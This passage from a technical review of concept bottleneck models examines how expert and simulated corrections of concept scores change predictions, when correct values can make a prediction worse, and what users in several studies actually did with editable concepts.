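The effect of corrections depended on the training scheme. The independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the other two before any correction but the best of the three once all ten findings were right. This is consistent with its training, since only its label predictor had learned from true values. Corrections also helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the label predictor's three-layer network with a weighted sum, although accuracy before correction was similar. They could not explain why corrections helped less.

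On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, so one query settled all the concepts for wing colour. They chose the groups at random and had to correct several before accuracy rose much. Only the joint model, the most accurate of the three without corrections, did not improve. This may be partly because its label predictor takes raw values, which have no natural setting for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that passed on probabilities instead was less accurate without corrections but improved more with them.

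Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because their simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same concept values. They skipped concepts that were not visible in the photograph, but each correction still copies the value listed for the species, so enough corrections identify the species.

### Training a model to expect corrections

When a concept embedding model gives a low probability to a concept that is present, little of the label's gradient reaches c⁺, the vector that a correction would bring in. The gradient is multiplied by the predicted probability p, so at p = 0.1, c⁺ gets a tenth of the gradient it would get at p = 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set p to its true value for a random quarter of the concepts during training, which gives c⁺ the full gradient when those concepts are present.

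Models trained with these random corrections responded significantly better to corrections at test time than models trained without them, both on CUB and on CelebA, the face task with an incomplete concept list. On CelebA, they were also more accurate than ordinary bottlenecks after a large share of the concepts had been corrected. Replacing more than a quarter of the values in training brought little further benefit, and accuracy without corrections fell slightly as the share rose.

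The same training helped other designs less. Ordinary bottlenecks improved a little on CUB and got worse on CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had expected this because, with a complete list of concepts, replacing more and more of the scores makes joint training more like independent training, which works well with corrections. When the list is incomplete, the replacements act more like random noise and train the label predictor not to rely on any single concept. Corrections hardly affected the accuracy of hybrids, with or without the extra training.

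On CUB, independently trained bottlenecks tended to gain more accuracy from correct concept values than concept embedding models did. They also lost accuracy quickly when the simulated expert entered wrong values, while the embedding model could tolerate a few mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the vector for the wrong state still carries useful information about the label. If so, the tolerance comes from the same extra information that lets these models predict without relying fully on their concepts, and that information could weaken the effect of right corrections as well as wrong ones.

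### When a correct value makes the prediction worse

Correcting concepts can make some right predictions wrong even when overall accuracy rises. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that simulated corrections on CUB raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. They fixed 61% of the wrong predictions but made 10% of the right ones wrong. On ImageNet, corrections raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, fixing 41% of the wrong predictions and making 3% of the right ones wrong.

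One cause is that two errors can cancel. Suppose a patient has a cough but no fever, crackles or pneumonia. The model wrongly scores cough at 0 and crackles at 0.6, so the logit is 1.8 − 3.0 = −1.2 and the model correctly predicts no pneumonia. If a doctor correctly changes only the cough score to 1, the logit rises by 1.5 to 0.3 and the model wrongly predicts pneumonia. Correcting the crackles score as well lowers the logit to −1.5, which makes the prediction right again.

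Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average loss after the correction and R_∅ the average loss before it. They study hybrids, whose unlabelled units stay fixed during a correction. The label predictor has learned to read the scores and those units together, so a corrected score can create a combination that it handles badly.

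Verghese and colleagues' main theorem concerns the two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the paper, had proposed for benign leakage. They construct cases where localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired, yet correcting the concept increases the loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The cases are artificial, but they show that the two conditions don't guarantee benign leakage. In experiments, models with less complete concept lists tended to suffer more harm. Training models to predict well with every concept corrected reduced the harm from full correction, but did not reliably prevent harm when only some concepts were corrected, which is where most users will stop. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever one more correction raises the loss, and report that combining the two methods makes harm from partial correction much rarer and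 smaller.

A low harm score can mislead, however. Lai and colleagues split the effect of corrections into the increases in loss (harm) and the decreases (gain):

loss after correction = loss before + harm − gain

Corrections do little harm or good to a model that barely responds to them, and they can do less harm to a model whose predictions are already poor. When Lai and colleagues applied the new penalty on CUB with 80 different concept lists, harm fell but the loss rose in every case, and almost all of the increase in loss was present before any correction. They also trained models on breast ultrasound images, where the concepts are a radiologist's descriptors, such as the shape of a lesion's margin. Training against the worst possible correction instead of the average one lowered harm, but it reduced gain by more in all 21 comparisons, so the corrected predictions got worse.

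Corrections can also fail because the scores never measured the named concept, as the audits found for many wing and tail scores. *SL-CBM* (2026) replaced up to 110 concept values on CUB in three models. Accuracy improved only in its own model, which is trained to tie concepts to places in the image, and fell in the other two. The paper attributes this to concepts that those models had not learned faithfully. A mismatch in units may also have contributed, since one of the two is a post-hoc bottleneck, whose scores are not probabilities. Some irregular curves have no known cause. In *Certified, Not Explained*, AUROC rose to 0.893 with five corrected ratings but fell to 0.890 with six, and it rose steadily in only 7 of 15 runs.

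### What people do with the controls

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 lay players of Blackjack. All the dermatologists and half of the players could change the concept scores. The dermatologists judged ten skin images each and made 93 changes to concept scores, 14 of which altered the model's label. Their changes mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but the model's diagnoses did not generally improve. In Blackjack, changes improved accuracy or made no difference to it when the model was deliberately inaccurate, and lowered accuracy when the model was good.

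Furby and colleagues class 160 of the 243 changes in Blackjack as adjustments rather than corrections. In an adjustment, a player moved a slider part of the way or returned to the same concept, often to see how the model would react. The sliders may have encouraged this, since they allowed partial values even though most of the concepts were yes-or-no facts.

Bogani and colleagues used on/off buttons and much larger groups. In one task, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each participant judged ten items and got one of four kinds of support. The model used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of every ten. The table gives the participants' own accuracy in per cent.

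| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts, read-only | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts, editable | 83 | 83 |

For emails, participants were more accurate with any of the three kinds of support than alone, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, only the two versions with concepts significantly beat working alone. The label itself accounted for 5 of the 7 points of improvement on emails and 6 of the 10 on sparrows. Showing the concepts as well added 2 points on emails and 3 on sparrows, and making them editable added at most one more, but none of these further gains was statistically significant. The comparison with unaided participants is a little less secure for sparrows, because 130 of the 196 people who failed attention checks there came from the unaided group.

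People were more likely to change wrong concepts than right ones. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones for sparrows, and 22% and 9% for emails. They were right on 88% of the sparrow photographs where they changed a concept and 79% of the others, but they chose when to make changes, so the changes themselves may not explain the difference. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

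Simulated correction raised accuracy on the sparrows far more than correction by participants did. Given true concept values, the label predictor was right on all 59 test photographs, compared with 81.4% when it used the model's own concept scores. Participants who could edit the concepts scored 83% on photographs where the model alone scored 80%. The two sets of photographs differ, but a simulated expert fixes every wrong concept, while these participants left two thirds of them unchanged.

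On the email task, test accuracy is 92.3% with the model's own concept scores and 93% with the true concept values. Bogani and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a familiar task and vague concepts, but even perfect corrections would have added less than a percentage point on average.

Simulations also assume that each concept has one true value that the user knows. When two of the researchers labelled the study items independently, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Simulations also score the model's label after correction, but a real user can overrule that label. In an exploratory analysis of sparrow photographs the model classified correctly, Bogani and colleagues found that errors in the displayed concepts made people with read-only concepts more likely to reject the correct label. People who could edit the concepts did not show this tendency.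 The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042), but it suggests that editable concepts have a benefit that simulated corrections would not show.
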